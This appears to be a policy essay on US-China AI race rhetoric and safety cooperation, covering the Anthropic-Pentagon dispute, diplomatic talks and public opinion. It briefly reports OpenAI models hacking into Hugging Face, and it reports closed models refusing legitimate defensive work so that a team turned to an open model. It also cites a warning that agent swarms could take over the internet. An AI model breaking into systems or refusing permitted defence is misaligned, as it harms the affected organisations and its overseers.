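Government pressure can also weaken a company's own safety rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and in 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. One of the laws it used defines supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

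The race framing was a fairly direct part of the background to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told officials to write terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts, a policy that Anthropic's limits contradicted. But any army would dislike letting a supplier decide which missions its software may support, so the Pentagon could have made the same demand even if there were no Chinese AI.

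The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

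The majority treated developers' ability to change a model after release as a danger, although developers need that ability for safety, for example to correct dangerous behaviour. The ruling did not depend on finding that America was in a race. Courts often defer to the government on national security, so calling a contract dispute a security matter probably helped the Pentagon more than any talk of China. Other companies may now hesitate to set limits in public. The company that received the label itself describes AI as a contest with China and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so sharing the framing gave it little protection.

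### Secrets companies would keep anyway

Companies also withhold information for ordinary business reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training method or hardware, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Its main competitors, including Google, were American, so it had a commercial reason for secrecy regardless of any threat from China.

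A more recent case is harder to interpret. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic had given access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

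Fear of China would explain the redactions, but so would fear of OpenAI, or a belief at Anthropic that AI is advancing dangerously fast and should not be sped up further. The company's stated reason fits all three. METR saw the evidence and could tell the public what it concluded, so readers know more than they would have without an outside evaluator. They still can't check METR's reasoning on a question that matters a great deal to anyone writing safety rules.

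California's SB 53 lets companies black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or national security, among other reasons, but they must describe the justification. Over time, those explanations should show how often companies cite each of these two grounds.

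## Has the race framing crowded out safety cooperation between the United States and China?

In July 2025 Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance", and that the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is the most direct testimony that the race framing has damaged safety cooperation, but it is second-hand, and we can't tell what those people would have achieved if the line had been different. Beijing was still raising the subject of cooperation three days after the plan came out, when China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

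In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make the wider claim that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers in public, and would make it much harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They value joint research because it would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it. But most of this is about what a race would do, and they concede that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

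Some cooperation has already ended. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes without China. The following month the two governments renewed their old agreement on scientific cooperation but left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The Biden administration made both decisions, partly because it feared that joint research would help China's armed forces, and it might have made them even without the race framing.

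Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, thinks the race framing makes it politically difficult to cooperate without seeming to concede an advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders faced this difficulty in the spring of 2026, when he called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within weeks, Bessent was arranging talks with Beijing.

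### Why appeals to humanity tend to fail

People who call for cooperation on AI often ask governments to put humanity ahead of the nation. Securitization theorists have long doubted that such appeals can succeed. In *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver argued that nations and states make the most effective referent objects (the things to be protected) because their members already feel they belong together, and a rival strengthens that feeling. The Cold War was a lasting macrosecuritization because each bloc had an enemy, but humanity as a whole has no human rival to unite it against a dangerous technology that both sides want.

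Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation on why states fail to act on threats to humanity, argued that their response depends on whether the great powers agree that they share the threat. They seldom agree when the balance of power is unstable, because each sees the dangerous technology as protection against its rivals. The failure of the Baruch Plan for atomic energy fits this argument well.

Rendall's own 2026 article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, is about nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors cite it for the point that, because there has been no nuclear war so far, states behave as if deterrence will never fail. They fear similar complacency about AI if early systems seem well aligned.

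Rivals can still reach agreements that suit them, as they did with the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 2015 promise on commercial hacking. The theory predicts that governments will not give up something valuable for humanity's sake alone.

### Words and agreements since 2023

If race language crowds out cooperation, there should be less cooperation when the language is louder. The table compares the two.

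| Date | How American officials or advisers described AI | What the United States and China did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | As a risk in public, and often as a contest with China in private | Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks |
| May 2024 | Much the same | Held a day of talks in Geneva, without a joint statement |
| November 2024 | A commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI | Agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
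| February 2025 | Vice President Vance warned against heavy regulation | China signed the Paris summit's statement and the United States did not |
| July 2025 | "Winning the Race" | Published rival plans |
| May 2026 | Bessent wanted America to set the global standard | Agreed to hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | Held a first round and promised a channel for AI incidents |
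| November 2026 | Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead | Reached an understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, despite objections from some British politicians. The declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It described AI in terms of risk and named no enemy, but it was not binding.

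Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI. In Geneva the following May, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two sides did not announce another round. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, so disputes unrelated to AI could stop AI safety talks too.

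The statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi made in Peru in November 2024, required little of either government, since neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles. It still has some value, because other states might want such a system. Rendall and his co-authors note that the Soviet Union built one known as the "dead hand" to help automate retaliation, and that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to do the same.

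The Paris summit fits the claim about crowding out better. Vance warned other governments in his speech there against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. But Britain, which was not racing China, also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity and did not cover national security enough. The statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so the refusals did little harm to safety cooperation.

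### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. Garekar reports that he warned AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. He did not think one company could solve this by slowing down alone, and he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

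In 2023, Amodei had argued against a pause, saying it would help adversaries. His essay suggests that people who see AI as a contest with China can still ask for an agreement with China if the technology frightens them enough.

Trump replied the next day, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a day later he called the warnings a hoax. These are different reasons for refusing, because if Trump thought the danger was invented, he would have had no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry.

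Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, is a better example of the framing's effect. He accepted that AI needed "some guardrails", but he also said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat, and he proposed a meeting with industry leaders. Concern about the race gives someone who holds both views a reason to do less about a danger he believes in.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave another reason. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down. Amodei's supporters would answer that a company that slows down alone only loses its place to the others, and countries face the same problem.

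On 23 September Amodei and Altman argued for international cooperation on AI at the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

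This was a macrosecuritizing move addressed to states. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, much as Buzan and Wæver would have predicted.

### What the governments wrote down

The two governments were meanwhile making more modest arrangements. Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, published four months later, Stan (2026) reported no signed agreement.

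The dialogue began in New York in late September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Two days after attacking globalist schemes, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him at the White House, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

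ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that both governments published after the visit, which match almost word for word. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" or "SI". China's statement still called it AI. Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

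Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that meeting left a thinner written record. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should stay "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes their approaches as contrasting, since Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

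Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither has explained how it would work.

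Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A rule about "any" decision would cover the choice of each target, but a general might satisfy a rule about "major" actions by approving a campaign and leaving software to pick a thousand targets. A government could follow the second rule while changing almost nothing it does now.

### Why the talks advanced anyway

Race language was at least as strong in 2026 as before, yet the two governments cooperated more on AI that year than in 2024. So the language alone cannot have prevented talks. Several other factors better explain how much the two governments have cooperated.

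Trade explains much of the timing of the talks. The Geneva talks followed a thaw between Biden and Xi, and the 2026 talks followed a trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea in October 2025. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Bessent and He, who were already meeting to lead the trade negotiations, also held the first AI dialogue. In September the leaders extended the truce by two months and promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

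Better trade relations did not settle the dispute over chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* describes the new trade board as a way to manage tension over non-sensitive goods, which excludes advanced chips and AI. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Although the Commerce Department instead tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, the leaders still discussed AI guardrails.

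Growing fear of AI probably explains why these officials took up the subject. Trump and Xi announced no AI dialogue at their meeting in October 2025. By the time they met in Beijing, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Bessent. Carnegie Endowment argued for talks that month, saying that new American models were finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades and that Chinese models would soon do the same. Bessent told CNBC he wanted a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Such cooperation serves each country's own interests, since a criminal with a powerful hacking tool could rob banks in either one.

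That summer OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it got help from an open Chinese model instead. Developers were also growing more fearful. Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Xiao works, saw leaders of laboratories in both countries increasingly agreeing that safety was important.

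The race language may even have made talks easier for Trump. Appearing with Chinese scientists hurt Sanders because his critics could call him naive about China. Few people could credibly say that about a president who kept saying he wanted to beat it. Nixon had a similar advantage when he went to Beijing in 1972. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why the framing hurt Sanders but did not stop a Treasury secretary.

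### Why the agreements are thin

None of the agreements limits what either country may build. One reason, according to Rendall and his co-authors, is that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count. A treaty restricting superintelligence would need monitoring that governments may refuse, and better algorithms may in time let people build it on widely available hardware. The promise about military AI would be even harder to check, because no outsider can see whether an officer really considered a strike before approving it. The agreements made so far avoid the problem by requiring nothing that needs inspection.

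Distrust would make inspection difficult even without race talk. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping technology from them. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. American officials suspect that China wants rules that would end America's lead. The chip controls add to the Chinese suspicion, and would do so however they were described.

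The incident channel could still be useful. Xiao points out that a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack, and that AI's speed leaves officials little time to find out which it is. An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake would be much less dangerous if somebody in Washington could quickly tell Beijing it was a mistake. The 1963 Cold War hotline limited no weapons either, and the first treaty to limit the superpowers' missile launchers came nine years later. But a channel works only if both sides use it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

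The race framing probably did the most damage to cooperation that requires sacrifice. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a summary of an essay collection, Verity Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI but argues that calling it an arms race narrows the opportunities to collaborate. The framing is compatible with a hotline, since rivals also want to avoid accidents. But a joint slowdown would require the leading country to give up some of its advantage, and "whoever wins AI wins" is an argument against doing so. Even without the race framing, Trump's disbelief, the difficulty of checking compliance and the companies' divided opinions might have been enough to defeat the slowdown.

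### Racing first and negotiating later

Some people who worry about superintelligence want America to race for the sake of safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on alignment when the technology became most dangerous. America could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. Amodei described a similar plan that year. A group of democracies would pull ahead and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if those countries became liberal democracies, and any that refused would face a stronger army.

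The view that the United States should gain a stronger position before it cooperates with China on safety has some support. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. China's 2015 promise not to hack for commercial gain also came after the United States threatened sanctions. And someone who thinks China would break any promise has good reason to want the stronger position first.

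Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner's plan leaves out how China would respond. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the government of a nuclear-armed country without unbearable losses. They also doubt that the winner would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside America.

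The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. The United States made the offer when only it had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused and built its own. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would give a far greater advantage than a few early bombs, but a greater advantage would also give China a stronger reason to act before the United States had it. By September 2026, Amodei no longer wanted to wait and asked for negotiations while the race was still on.

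In November Bessent put forward a milder version of the same idea. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The American lead has so far brought Washington no visible concession on AI safety, since China had already said publicly that humans should control AI.

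Rendall and his co-authors propose that a government could publish alignment methods whether or not its rival reciprocates, which would require neither a lead nor a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The same reasoning could apply to AI, but sharing would be harder, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a rival's army.

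### Do the two publics want international rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

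Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first, and their preference for international rules was about a quarter as strong. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the Chinese preference was too weak to be statistically significant.

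Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. The race framing might have caused this reluctance, but the survey cannot show that, because it measured opinions only once and did not vary how it described the rivalry. Americans and Chinese people may instead trust international bodies less, or expect their own governments to be strong enough to regulate AI alone. Pooled across countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the subject on which Bessent says the two leaders agreed. The survey also had no questions about agreements between the two countries, so a Chinese respondent who prefers national regulation might still welcome a hotline to Washington.
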